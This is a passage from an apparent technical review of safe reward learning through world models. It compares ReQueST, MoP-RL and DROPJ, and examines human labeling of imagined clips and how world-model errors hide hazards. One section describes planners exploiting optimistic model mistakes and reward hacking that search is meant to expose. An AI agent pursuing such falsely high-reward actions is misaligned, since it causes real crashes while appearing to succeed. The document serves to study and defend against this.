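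Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a leading method that learns from preferences without a world model. One task was a maze, which the agent saw either as a pair of coordinates or as an image. In another, a robot arm had to reach an itch on a person's arm and scratch it without pressing too hard. Each method received 60 preferences in the coordinate maze, 1,000 in the image maze and 80 in the scratching task.

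| Task | Method | Real rollouts for exploration | Real rollouts while learning preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| Maze, coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, image | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, image | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | average reward −46.1 |
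| Scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | average reward −26.9 |

Two demonstrations brought MoP-RL to 100% success in the coordinate maze after only 18 rollouts, and ten raised its success in the image maze from 25% to 69%. The researchers also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward is hard to write by hand.

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far fewer interactions with the environment, but this depends on which interactions one counts. In the coordinate maze, MoP-RL used a total of 1,030 real rollouts and PEBBLE used 350. On the itch task, MoP-RL used about 2,500 and PEBBLE about 250, although MoP-RL also got a better result. MoP-RL used fewer rollouts overall only in the image maze. The researchers answer that the same world model can serve many users with different preferences. If PEBBLE had to start afresh for each user of the coordinate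 maze, MoP-RL would need fewer rollouts in total from the fourth user on.

The kind of exploration matters for safety, as well as the amount. In the coordinate maze, the agent moved at random. In the other tasks, it received a reward for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. This is an effective way to collect varied recordings, but it would be unsafe for a robot arm next to a person. Liu and colleagues did not count unsafe states, and left safety-critical tasks and a study with human users to future work.

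### Driving inside the world model

Kazantzidis and colleagues asked people for preferences. Their method is called DROPJ, short for dream-world reward learning from one-shot human preferences and justifications. The "dream world" is the world model. "One-shot" means that a person produces all the clips in a single session, whereas ReQueST alternates between computing clips and collecting labels.

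A program cuts 20-step clips from the person's drives inside the world model and shows them in random pairs. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which one is better or whether they are equal. The safety answers are the justifications.

The program turns each set of answers into a target probability that the reward model should assign to the left clip being better. With ordinary preferences, the target is 1 if the person prefers the left clip, 0 if they prefer the right one and 0.5 for a tie. DROPJ uses 1 and 0 only when exactly one clip is unsafe. When both are safe, a preference for the left clip gives 0.75 and a preference for the right one gives 0.25. When both are unsafe, the target is 0.5.

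Suppose the left clip shows a car that has barely moved and the right clip shows a car that has taken a bend well, both on the road. The person answers yes, yes and right, so the target is 0.25. An untrained reward model might give both clips the same total reward and therefore predict 0.5. Training then raises the right clip's total relative to the left's. The adjustment is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the target, initially 0.25, and falls to zero once the right clip is ahead by ln 3 (about 1.1), because the predicted probability is then 25%.

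Now suppose the left car had ended up on the grass. The answers to the first two questions are then no and yes, the third no longer applies, and the target is 0. The push at the start is 0.5, twice as strong as before, and it doesn't reach zero at any finite gap between the two cars' scores. Training therefore widens the gap for as long as it runs, and the reward model learns to score driving on the grass much lower than driving slowly.

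This argument is about which labels have the most influence during training. It does not guarantee how the reward model will score a situation that the labels never covered, although Kazantzidis and colleagues present a version of it as a proof that the model will put safety first. The targets also do not directly compare one danger with another. If one car brushes the kerb and the other drives off into the grass and never returns, both clips are unsafe and the pair counts as a tie.

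### What driving and safety reasons added

In Car Racing, all the driving together took about five minutes, slightly longer than ReQueST took to compute a single clip. The driven clips also scored higher for variety. This score comes from sliding a window along each clip and measuring how different the states inside it are, and a window that contains two identical states scores zero. Because the score measures variety within a clip, a higher score does not mean that the clips together cover more kinds of danger.

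Driving clearly saves time, but the evidence that it also produces a better agent is weaker. The gain in return (the total reward in a run) had a p-value of 0.06 over ten test runs for each agent. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues called this gain significant in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of this work, but the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

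Changing the form of feedback had a larger effect. A category label took 1.66 seconds on average and a preference about 7 seconds, so the researchers compared the methods by the total time a person spent answering. From about 20 minutes on, preferences gave considerably higher returns than category labels for the same time. Preferences did not clearly reduce driving on the grass until the researchers added the safety questions, which took less than a second more per pair.

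In the conference version, the car trained on ordinary preferences, where every choice has full weight, had a mean return of 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass or the kerb. The car trained with the safety reasons had a mean return of 2,097 and spent 0.0% of its steps on the grass. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.006 for the return and p = 0.02 for the grass). Since a new patch of road earns 10 points and a step on the grass costs 1, the car covered about 210 patches per run with the safety reasons, compared with about 249 without them. Kazantzidis and colleagues saw the car trained with safety reasons slow down carefully before bends that the other cars took too fast. An ordinary agent that learned from the game's own score reached a return of about 2,800.

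This looks like a good tradeoff for a car in a city. Most of the labels came from one person, but a second person labeled the same pairs and largely agreed with the first on safety. The car trained on the second person's labels also stayed off the grass, with a return of 2,086.

But the result depends heavily on the weights. The researchers trained cars with 16 combinations, varying the weights of safety reasons and other reasons between 0.6 and 1. With 0.9 for safety and 0.75 for other reasons, safety still outranked everything else, yet the car spent 11.7% of its steps on the grass, nearly twice the figure for ordinary preferences with no safety reasons. One possible reason is that a target of 0.9 is met when the safe clip leads by about 2.2, only twice the lead that separates good driving from dull driving, so the planner may still gain by crossing some grass. The safety label apparently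 has to be absolute to work well, although the proof requires only that safety have the higher weight.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also built a harder version of the game with potholes and slow-moving cars. In this version, the person names the most serious fault in each pair, and each type of fault has its own weight. With potholes alone, giving less weight to reasons unrelated to safety improved both return and safety, as before. With cars added, the benefit was less clear. The reduced weight led to fewer collisions with cars but more contact with potholes and grass.

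In this version, the weights mainly let the designer choose between dangers. When the researchers lowered the weight for grass from 1 to 0.98, the car hit very few potholes and no other cars, but it often drove onto the grass to stay away from them. Lowering the weight for collisions to 0.98 led to more collisions, as expected, but the car also hit more potholes, because a collision often knocked it into one. When one kind of accident can cause another, a designer can't predict a weight's effect from the kind of accident it applies to and has to test it.

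### Counting every real violation

Kazantzidis and colleagues state that every method they tested inside the world model, including ReQueST, had zero unsafe states during training, while the ordinary agent spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass. Reddy and colleagues describe learning to recognize unsafe states without visiting any. Rahtz and colleagues more cautiously describe the number as close to zero, excluding the contractors' mistakes. All three descriptions leave out whatever happened while a person or an agent was first recording behavior in the real environment.

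| Work | Real behavior recorded for the world model | Unsafe events in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, Car Racing | Random driving by the agent | No count |
| Rahtz and colleagues | About 15,000 runs by contractors trying to stay safe | Contractors' mistakes, 3 to 20 times fewer than the ordinary agent's falls |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 to 5,000 rollouts per task, random or seeking novelty | No count |
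| Kazantzidis and colleagues | 600 to 800 runs by a person, some deliberately unsafe | No count |

Random exploration is the hardest to defend, because nothing in it steers the agent away from harm. Reddy and colleagues, who used it to keep their experiments simple, point out that one world model can be reused for any number of later tasks. Reuse lowers the number of accidents per task, but it doesn't undo the ones that happened during data collection, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

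The published results imply that the contractors fell roughly 45 times or more in each arena without walls, because the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case and ReQueST reduced falls by a factor of 20 at most. Rahtz and colleagues write that they didn't try very hard to prevent these falls and that rewarding contractors for care would help. Recording people at work they already do would add no accidents. Unsafe recordings may not be necessary, since the agent was about as safe when the researchers removed them and repeated the labeling and training.

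Kazantzidis and colleagues drove onto the grass on purpose in some of their recordings so that the world model would include failures. They recorded 600 runs of Car Racing, each 1,000 steps long. If 8.3% of those steps were off the road, the recordings would contain as much driving on grass as the ordinary agent's training. They don't report the true share, but it is probably lower because the driving was mostly careful. A deliberate violation is also less dangerous than the same event in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the person chooses the place and the speed, which an agent learning by trial and error can't do for its first crash.

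Trial runs also add to the total. Rahtz and colleagues could not find a reliable way to judge a reward model in advance, so they chose its settings by how well the resulting agent performed in the "real" game, which they acknowledge would not be possible in an actual deployment. Their training count leaves out any falls in those trials. In Car Racing, Kazantzidis and colleagues tested 16 combinations of weights. If each of these cars had ten test runs, as the others did, together they spent about 48,000 steps on the grass, almost as many as the ordinary agent did while learning. The tests were meant to study the weights, not to choose them, but a designer who had to find good weights by trial on a real road would cause the same amount of unsafe driving.

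"Zero unsafe states in training" means that the agent took no actions in the real environment while people labeled clips and the reward model learned from them. MoP-RL does not meet even this definition, because its agent acts in the real environment throughout. The description is accurate for ReQueST and DROPJ, but it does not cover the recordings used to build the world model or the trial runs used to choose settings. A comparison of these methods with ordinary reinforcement learning on a real robot would have to include accidents from both the recordings and the trial runs.

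## Can people judge imagined behavior reliably?

A well-known early attempt to have people judge computer-generated examples went badly. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to teach a program to tell handwritten digits apart, such as a 5 from a 7, by letting it make up images and ask a person about them. Their earlier paper, *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, describes the method. The program takes one real image of each digit and draws a line between them, so that every point on the line is a blend of the two. It asks about the midpoint. If the answer is 5, the change from 5 to 7 must lie in the half nearer the 7, so the program asks about the middle of that half. Five questions narrow the change down to about 3% of the line. When a computer gave the answers, the method learned two test functions to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, while standard training had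 stalled at about 90% after 150 hours.

When a person answers the questions, the same procedure soon produces the images that are hardest to judge. After one or two questions, every blend is close to the point where a 5 turns into a 7 and looks like a smear with strokes of both. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) write in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that people gave very inconsistent answers about these blends. They add that psychologists find the same inconsistency with concepts in general, because people rarely agree even with themselves on exactly where a concept ends.

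*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes the original report and describes the task differently. Lang and Baum expected errors if people had to type a label for each image as it flashed up, so they let people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on one that lay "right at the edge of recognizability". The resulting classifier did worse than three standard methods that had extra real examples instead, and worse than putting the boundary exactly halfway between the two starting images, which requires no human answers. Bary objects that this result shows only that people are bad at one unintuitive task, and that other questions about invented examples might suit them better.

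The difficulty extends beyond digits and halving a line. A label is most useful to a program when the program can't predict it, and predictions are least certain near the boundary between two classes. ReQueST searches for examples on which its classifiers disagree, which also leads it to the boundary. In the navigation task, those queries gathered around the edges of the goal and the trap. A computer can determine which side of an edge a point is on at any distance, but a person often can't when the point is very close. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) still names examples that no human can label as the main drawback of synthesized queries.

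Better images help to some extent. In *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models*, Huijser and van Gemert (2017) used a generative model to produce a row of images that gradually change from one class to the other, and asked annotators where the change happens. Lang and Baum asked a similar question, but their images were smeared by pixel averaging. When Huijser and van Gemert used a trained classifier in place of the annotator, training on its answers worked better than training on ordinary labels under every selection strategy they tried. Huijser and van Gemert also found that people could mark the point of change effectively, so part of Lang and Baum's trouble may have come from their images.

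### Incomprehensible driving clips

Reddy and colleagues found that in Car Racing, ReQueST's optimizer produced clips that made no sense to a viewer, even when they gave realism a high weight. They restricted the search so that it had to start from a real frame recorded in the game, not one it had generated, and could no longer adjust later frames directly. The world model predicts several possible next frames and gives each a weight, and the search could now change only the actions and these weights. Every new frame was therefore a blend of frames the model had predicted as possible.

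Bary describes a similar proposal from learning theory, to limit a program's queries to examples close to real ones. The two proposals have similar drawbacks. A search that stays near recorded driving produces clips people can follow, but it is less likely to find a danger unlike anything in the recordings.

Reddy and colleagues report that the changes made the clips more comprehensible. They didn't measure how well people could label the clips, because a program supplied the labels, and a classifier will label even an unrecognizable image. In a separate test on digits, they searched a compressed representation instead of pixels, and they describe the most uncertain images as ambiguous but coherent. These improve on Lang and Baum's blurs, although a person still might not know which digit an image shows.

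They also suggest using this kind of ambiguity to decide when to stop labeling. If a person can easily judge the clips on which the classifiers disagree most, the reward model still has something to learn, but if the person finds them hard too, it may be time to stop.

Examples that people can't label confidently matter more when the labels are about safety. In one of their formal models, Angluin and colleagues let the person answer "I don't know" and then allow the program to classify that example either way. They reason that if nobody can be sure about a blur between a 5 and a 7, it doesn't matter how the program classifies it. This is sensible for digits, since few people write such a blur. But a car with one wheel on the kerb is an ordinary event, and a planner will act on whatever score the reward model gives it.

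### Two people, 600 pairs

The best evidence on human labels for imagined behavior comes from DROPJ, in which people compare short clips of driving inside a world model and say whether each clip is safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their two labelers' answers on the same 600 pairs of clips. Both labelers skipped 172 of the pairs. The table shows the other 428. A pair is safety-critical if the car enters an unsafe state in at least one of its clips.

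| | Safety-critical pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 287 | 75 |
| Different answers | 6 | 22 |
| Only one person answered | 32 | 6 |
| Total | 325 | 103 |

When both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the safety-critical pairs and 23% of the others. Most disagreements were about debatable driving, such as a car that veers slightly toward the grass and corrects itself, or takes a bend close to the kerb, but a few were oversights. The higher rate for the other pairs makes sense, because choosing the better of two safe drives is partly a matter of taste, while whether a car is on the grass is mostly a matter of fact.

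The 2% is encouraging, but it excludes every pair that either person found too hard. The two people gave the same answer on 362 pairs, or 60% of the total. They could also agree and both be wrong, for instance if both mistook a badly drawn kerb for road. No one could check their answers against the game's own score.

Small differences between the two people's judgments affected how the car drove. The second person treated most cases at the road's edge as safe, whereas the first had marked them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second person's labels came close to the edge slightly more often.

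Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested how many wrong answers DROPJ can tolerate. When they changed 60% of the answers on pairs where both cars stayed on the road, agents trained with DROPJ lost some return but hardly drove on the grass. The same changes harmed agents trained on ordinary preferences much more, because every answer there has full weight. When the researchers changed the safety-critical answers instead, DROPJ still partly worked at error rates up to 10% but failed above 15%.

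That margin over 2% disagreement may be less reassuring than it looks, because the corrupted answers were chosen at random and correct labels on similar clips could partly make up for them. A person who misunderstands one kind of danger will mislabel it every time. If that kind made up 2% of the pairs, the overall error rate would still look low, but the reward model would learn that the danger was safe.

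### What happens to the skipped clips

Labelers in DROPJ could skip a pair of clips for several reasons, including hallucination, when the world model draws something that makes no sense. The instructions also told them to skip a pair if one clip showed the car returning from the grass to the road and the other showed it leaving the road, because both cars had been unsafe but calling them equal might mislead the reward model. The same applied when one car was returning and the other stayed on the grass. Some of the skipped pairs therefore clearly showed dangerous driving, but Kazantzidis and colleagues don't report how many of the 172 skipped pairs did.

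A skipped pair takes the labeler's time and adds nothing to the training data. Skipping probably also leaves accidents underrepresented in that data, because accidents are rare and world models tend to render events badly when trained on few examples of them. When the researchers added potholes and other cars to the game, they raised the number of preference queries from 500 to as many as 1,500, partly because people had to skip more hallucinated clips.

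Suppose 30 of 600 pairs show a car about to hit a pedestrian. At an average skipping rate of 29%, about 21 would get a label. If the pedestrian usually dissolves into the road and people skip 90% of these pairs, only three would. Coverage, the share of real hazards that appear among the rollouts shown to labelers, would be the same in both cases, so it can be high even when the reward model learns almost nothing about pedestrians. Counting hazards among the clips that people labeled, and recording what each skipped clip seemed to show, would be more informative.

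### Judging danger on a screen

People may judge even a clear clip differently from the same scene on the street. In research on driving and walking simulators, a simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same results as reality, and relative validity if its results differ by a scale factor. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* describes the absolute validity of driving simulators as limited. This matters when choosing labels, because someone who finds everything about 20% less dangerous on a screen can still tell which of two clips is worse, but may misjudge whether a clip is safe. Judging whether a clip is safe depends on a fixed threshold, and so do the answers to DROPJ's safety questions.

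In *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020), thirty people did a task similar to a labeler's. They watched a vehicle approach and indicated when it was no longer safe to cross, both on a real road and in a virtual-reality headset. In the headset they responded significantly later, when the vehicle was fewer seconds away. Their decisions on the real road depended on how long the vehicle would take to arrive, but in the headset they seemed to rely on its distance and neglect its speed.

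Labelers who judge by distance would get comparisons wrong as well as thresholds. A car 40 meters away arrives in 4.8 seconds at 30 km/h and in 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h. These labelers would call the two situations equally dangerous, and a reward model trained on their labels would give speed too little weight.

The error doesn't always go in the same direction. In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues compared a test track, a headset and a room with images projected around the participant, with 30 people in each. Participants stepped forward when they thought the gap between two approaching vehicles was big enough. They accepted the most gaps on the real track, so they were more cautious in the simulators. Vehicle speed affected their decisions and safety margins in both simulators but not on the track. Different tasks may explain why one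 study found too little caution and the other too much, but if the direction of the error depends on the task, a designer can't correct labels with a single factor. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, by contrast, found no statistical difference between matched real and virtual settings on at least some of its measures, which included the intention to cross and the perceived risk.

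Drivers also react differently when nothing can hurt them. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) sent a gym ball one meter across into the path of 41 drivers traveling at 60 km/h. Twenty-eight of them drove a real car on a track and then, weeks later, a simulator with a moving cabin. The other 13 drove only the simulator, so the researchers could check whether having seen the ball before made a difference. In the real car, the ball raised drivers' heart rates by about five beats a minute, and they took about two more breaths a minute than in the simulator. The researchers found stress reactions only in the real car, although drivers braked 20% more often in the simulator. While driving at a steady speed without the hazard, drivers had the same heart rate and breathing in both.

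In *Portobello* (2024), people tried both an indoor simulator and one in a car on a real road. One participant felt that mistakes mattered less indoors, and another said the stakes seemed lower there even though the virtual pedestrians were the same.

Labelers may not need to feel afraid. A calm person can still recognize a near miss as unsafe, and may think more clearly than a frightened one. Stress probably matters more for questions of degree, such as how much room a car should leave a cyclist. The evidence on speed is more worrying because it concerns what people can perceive. All these studies used equipment that surrounds the viewer or moves with the car. People who label imagined rollouts usually watch a small, blurry video, so the results may understate the problem.

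### What a clip leaves out

Some dangers are not visible in images or video. Two videos of a robot arm touching a patient's skin can look identical even though one arm presses ten times as hard, and a hot pan looks like a cold one. Passengers feel hard braking as force, and the study *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) suggests that this affects their comfort. In its moving simulator, people found braking more uncomfortable in a dynamic driving style than in a calm one, even with no pedestrian in the way. According to the study, participants in an earlier experiment with a fixed simulator could not feel the difference between driving styles.

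Intent is also hard to see. A car that slows near a crossing may have detected the pedestrian, or it may be slowing for the bend behind her. It will stop the next time only in the first case.

Harm can also come after the clip ends. DROPJ's clips last 20 steps, about 0.6 seconds at the speed at which people drove inside the world model. A clip that ends half a second before a collision is still technically safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues noticed that labelers marked such clips down when choosing between two safe ones. In the version of the game with other cars, preferences between safe clips therefore carried safety information that the safety answers missed, and the researchers gave these preferences full weight in their reference model.

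People also fail to recognize some dangers in real life. *What is the difference between perceived and actual risk of distracted driving?* found that drivers on a real highway tended to underestimate the risk of tasks that took their eyes off the road. People judging a more realistic clip would make the same mistake. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of managing a public transit system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where the effects are spread over so much time and so many variables that a person may not be able to evaluate the agent's performance meaningfully.

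### Improving the labels

The simplest remedy is to let people answer "can't tell" and to keep those answers. A designer could then have the planner avoid states with that label until someone has judged them. This would make the agent more cautious, especially where the world model renders scenes poorly, but an overcautious car is usually easier to correct than one that has learned nothing about pedestrians.

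Longer clips would show more delayed harm and give the viewer more time to judge speed. But a world model's errors can build up from frame to frame, so a longer clip may also be less accurate. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia* suggests that sharper displays, longer approaches and sound might help people perceive speed better in virtual traffic. When the simulator already contains a number for speed or contact force, printing it next to the video would be even easier. That only helps if the number is right, and a world model that predicts only images doesn't have one.

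Software can also check for labeling mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained several reward models on answers they knew to be correct and compared each new answer with the models' average prediction. If the answer was far from that average, or the models' predictions differed widely, the program would prompt the person to look again. In a preliminary test on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, this easily caught clear-cut errors such as oversights. But the method needs an error-free set of answers to start with, and it will also flag correct labels on dangers that the models haven't learned about. A tired labeler who then changed a correct label would remove the information that the reward model lacked.

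For tasks too complex for anyone to judge unaided, Reddy and colleagues propose combining their method with recursive reward modeling or iterated amplification. In recursive reward modeling, people train AI assistants on easier evaluation tasks and then use them to help evaluate harder ones. Iterated amplification breaks a hard question into smaller ones that AI systems can answer, and trains a new system on the combined answers. In the drug example, one assistant might check for interactions and another might summarize how patients fared over a year. This shifts part of the difficulty to checking the assistants, because someone has to make sure their summaries don't leave out the harm.

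An AI model could also replace the labeler and judge the clips itself, but its overall rate of agreement with people would be a poor reason to trust it. The two people in the DROPJ comparison agreed on 93% of the pairs they both answered and disagreed on 28. An AI judge could match that 93% and have all 28 of its disagreements on safety-critical pairs. Its error rate on those pairs would then be nearly 10%, the most that DROPJ could even partly withstand. Its designers would need to measure agreement separately for dangerous clips, including the ones that people skipped. They would also need to compare its judgments with ones made in real traffic, because a model that perfectly imitates people watching a screen would ignore the speed of an approaching car whenever they do.

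## How do errors in the model hide hazards from labelers?

A labeler can only judge what a clip shows. When the model that generated the clip simulates the world inaccurately, a label can be correct for the clip but wrong for the situation the agent will meet after deployment. Labeling more carefully doesn't help, because nothing in the clip reveals the error.

A car approaching a wet bend illustrates four ways this can happen:

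- The model contains no wet roads, perhaps because nobody recorded any driving in the rain, so every bend that people see is dry.
- The model draws the wet road but shows the car holding it at a speed at which a real car would slide onto the grass.
- Each frame puts the car one centimeter too far from the edge. After 50 frames the error is half a meter, and a wheel that should be on the grass is on the road.
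- The planner finds an odd steering pattern for which the model predicts too much grip, and chooses it because it looks fast.

In every case, someone who labels the clip safe has described it accurately.

### Hazards that the model leaves out

The simplest cause is that nobody recorded the hazard. A world model trained only on dry roads has no examples of skids, so the cost model gets no labels on them. The cost model's output on a real wet road is then close to arbitrary. ReQueST's search for novelty doesn't help, because a realistic query can only show futures the world model can generate.

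A model can also fail to reproduce a hazard that was in its recordings. Rahtz and colleagues trained their world model to minimize the average squared difference between predicted and actual pixels. This measure gives far less weight to a nail on the road than to the sky, because the nail covers so few pixels. Wang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which two situations are equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. For instance, two cars at the same spot and speed may be equally likely to reach the next patch of road, though only one has brakes cool enough to stop.

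Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Kazantzidis and colleagues stopped at 600 recordings of Car Racing because more runs no longer reduced the world model's error on validation data, and because its images and predictions looked good. That is a sensible test for ordinary driving, but it can miss errors about rare hazards. Suppose one recorded step in 1,000 is on ice, and the model always predicts normal grip there but is perfect everywhere else. It would be right on 99.9% of steps despite getting every icy step wrong.

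### Failures that the model shows as successes

The cost model gets no labels for a hazard that the predictive model leaves out, and it can get false labels when the predicted outcome is wrong. For example, if a robot's gripper closes beside a glass but the predictive model shows the glass being lifted safely, a person will approve an action that would have knocked the glass over.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of seven world models with real runs. The researchers recorded two types of robot and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. The human-operated recordings lasted about two minutes each, and about 40% of the attempts in them failed. The researchers gave each model the first image and the recorded actions, then checked the generated video against the real outcome. In their leading example, the real gripper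 misses the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

An AI model that can interpret images scored outcomes by checking statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper" against the generated video. On AgiBot G2, the robot for which the researchers had collected special training data, the best model scored 72.5 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds. The other four models tested on that robot scored between 51 and 56. A shortage of failures in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because about 20% of the attempts in that data failed or were suboptimal.

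All the models predicted the arm much better than the objects it handled. On a measure of position, the model Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, and another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. One likely reason is that a model receives the arm's commands as input but has to predict how an object will respond to contact. This gap is misleading to labelers because an arm that moves correctly makes the rest of the clip look trustworthy.

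The outcome score counts errors in both directions. In one clip, the model left open a drawer that the robot had closed. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a real failure turns into an imagined success. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this by altering successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by gripping too weakly, letting go too early or tilting the wrist. They then checked whether the generated video still showed success, a tendency they call optimism bias. Of the 12 model configurations they tested, nine showed the failure less than half the time, and two showed it only 12.8% of the time. The best showed it 87.2% of the time, but Yang and colleagues had warned after a pilot study that this model's images were often too poor to show a recognizable success.

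Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's prediction combines how likely a future looks from the opening image alone with how well it fits the actions. Most robot recordings show successes, so the opening image strongly favors success. If the image makes success 19 times as likely as failure, and a weak grip fits failure 10 times as well as success, then success is still 1.9 times as likely. The model therefore shows success in about two-thirds of the clips.

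Further training can make this worse. After additional training on mostly successful recordings of one humanoid robot, the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo showed normal actions completing their task 92% of the time, up from 14%, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. A designer who watched only normal actions would conclude that the model had improved, even though labelers would see fewer dangers.

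A world model can also show a failure at the wrong stage of a task. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies inside seven world models and compared the results with those from a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality in most tests. When the task was to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, one of the world models, the figures were 6% and 46%. People who labeled DreamDojo's clips would teach a cost model a lot about bad placement but little about the bad grasps that caused most of the failures in the simulator.

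Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change. This is partly because the researchers chose pairs with sharply different success rates in the simulator, and even a model that made random errors would understate most of those differences. But labelers would still struggle to learn where the danger begins, because the models' clips of the two scenes in a pair would contain similar numbers of failures.

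### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far a model can drift from reality. One way to measure the error of a single step is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any one event. If this difference is at most ε for every state and action, then for any event E in a rollout of H steps:

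|P_real(E) − P_model(E)| ≤ Hε

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives this bound for the state reached after H steps. The bound also covers events along the way, because the state can include a record of them, such as whether the car has left the road.

The bound follows from comparing reality and the model when both start in the same state and run the same policy. As long as their states match, their random outcomes can be paired so that their next states differ with probability at most ε. The chance that their states differ at any point within H steps is therefore at most Hε. If their states never differ, the car leaves the road in both or in neither.

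With ε = 0.001 and H = 50, the bound is 0.05. A hazard that occurs in 1% of real runs could then occur in as many as 6% of imagined runs, or in none. Even an ordinary model can omit the hazard completely. If a car has a 0.02% chance of hitting ice at each step, it has about a 1% chance over 50 steps. A model with no ice has an error of only 0.0002 per step, a fifth of ε.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, obtained a tighter bound by tracking how much the two sets of predictions still overlap at each step. In the notation used here, it replaces Hε with 1 − (1 − ε)^H. Over 50 steps, this lowers the bound only from 0.05 to 0.049, but over 900 steps, a full episode in Rahtz and colleagues' game, it lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.59. To prove that their bound on errors in total reward cannot be improved, Lobel and Parr used two environments that differ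 only in their rewards and in a small chance at each step of entering a state with no reward and no way out. The second difference has the same structure as a hazard that exists in reality but not in the model.

A designer would need a per-step error below 0.0002 to guarantee that a 1% hazard appears at all in 50-step rollouts. This is hard to verify for a model that works from images, because the error has to stay below that limit in every state, including states nobody recorded.

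Shorter rollouts don't solve this problem. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the error in predicted value can grow with the square of the horizon, which is why some studies keep imagined rollouts under about ten steps. Shorter rollouts make the predictions more accurate, but they also give the car less time to hit ice. Over ten steps, it would hit ice in about 0.2% of real runs, and the bound would be 0.01. The allowed error is still five times the hazard's probability, as it was over 50 steps.

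The bound describes the worst case. Some of a model's errors will make it predict accidents that could never happen, rather than hide possible ones. But accidents are rare in recordings, so learned models tend to predict them poorly.

Video models also drift because they learn from clean recordings but later have to build each prediction on their own imperfect earlier predictions, according to *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a video world model. Duan and colleagues found that the best model's overall score on the AgiBot G2 robot fell from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over two minutes. The other models on that robot ended between about 27 and 35.

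Short clips limit this drift for labelers, and a deployed agent can correct some of it by regularly replanning from a new real image. But the agent in Rahtz and colleagues' work planned 100 steps ahead, while people labeled clips of at most 50 steps. The agent therefore relied on reward predictions for later, and probably blurrier, frames than the labelers had seen.

### Planners that exploit the model's mistakes

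Wang and colleagues point out that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The effect can be large even when such mistakes are rare. Suppose that for 1 in 100 action sequences, the model predicts an excellent result when the sequence would really end in a crash. A labeler who watches random clips will see one of these mistakes in about every hundred clips. An agent that simulates 128 random sequences, as Rahtz and colleagues' agent did, has a 72% chance of including at least one each time it plans. It will choose that sequence if the false prediction has the highest reward.

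ReQueST searches for behavior with high predicted reward to expose reward hacking before deployment, but this works only when the mistake is in the reward model. If the world model wrongly shows a car safely taking a wet bend at full speed, the search may well find that clip. The labeler will then see excellent driving and mark it good, which makes the reward model more confident about an action that would cause a crash.

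Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind something else. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A delay in carrying out the next command may then leave too little time to stop. The labelers were right to label clear paths as safe, but the model was wrong to predict that this path was clear.

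Training a policy inside the world model doesn't avoid the problem. The policy may no longer need the model after deployment, but Wang and colleagues note that it can retain the biases it learned from the model.

A policy's actions are sometimes easier to predict than a person's. Duan and colleagues tested five world models on actions that a trained policy had chosen on a real robot. Three models scored higher on outcomes than they had on actions chosen by people, and two scored lower. But the policy had learned from robot recordings, not from the world models, so its training had not pushed it toward their mistakes. The test therefore provides little evidence about a planner that searches a world model for high rewards.

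### How many hazards reach the cost model

Losses at each stage of the process multiply. As an illustration, suppose the world model can show 70% of real hazards, and the queries reach half of those. Labelers recognize 95% of the hazards that they see, and the cost model correctly generalizes from 90% of the ones they recognize. The share that the finished cost model catches is

0.70 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

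Coverage depends only on the first two stages, so it is 35% in this example. The table shows how much the system would gain if one stage were perfect.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Hazards left after this stage | Final share if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model can show the hazard | 70% | 70% | 43% |
| Queries reach it | 50% | 35% | 60% |
| Labelers recognize it | 95% | 33% | 32% |
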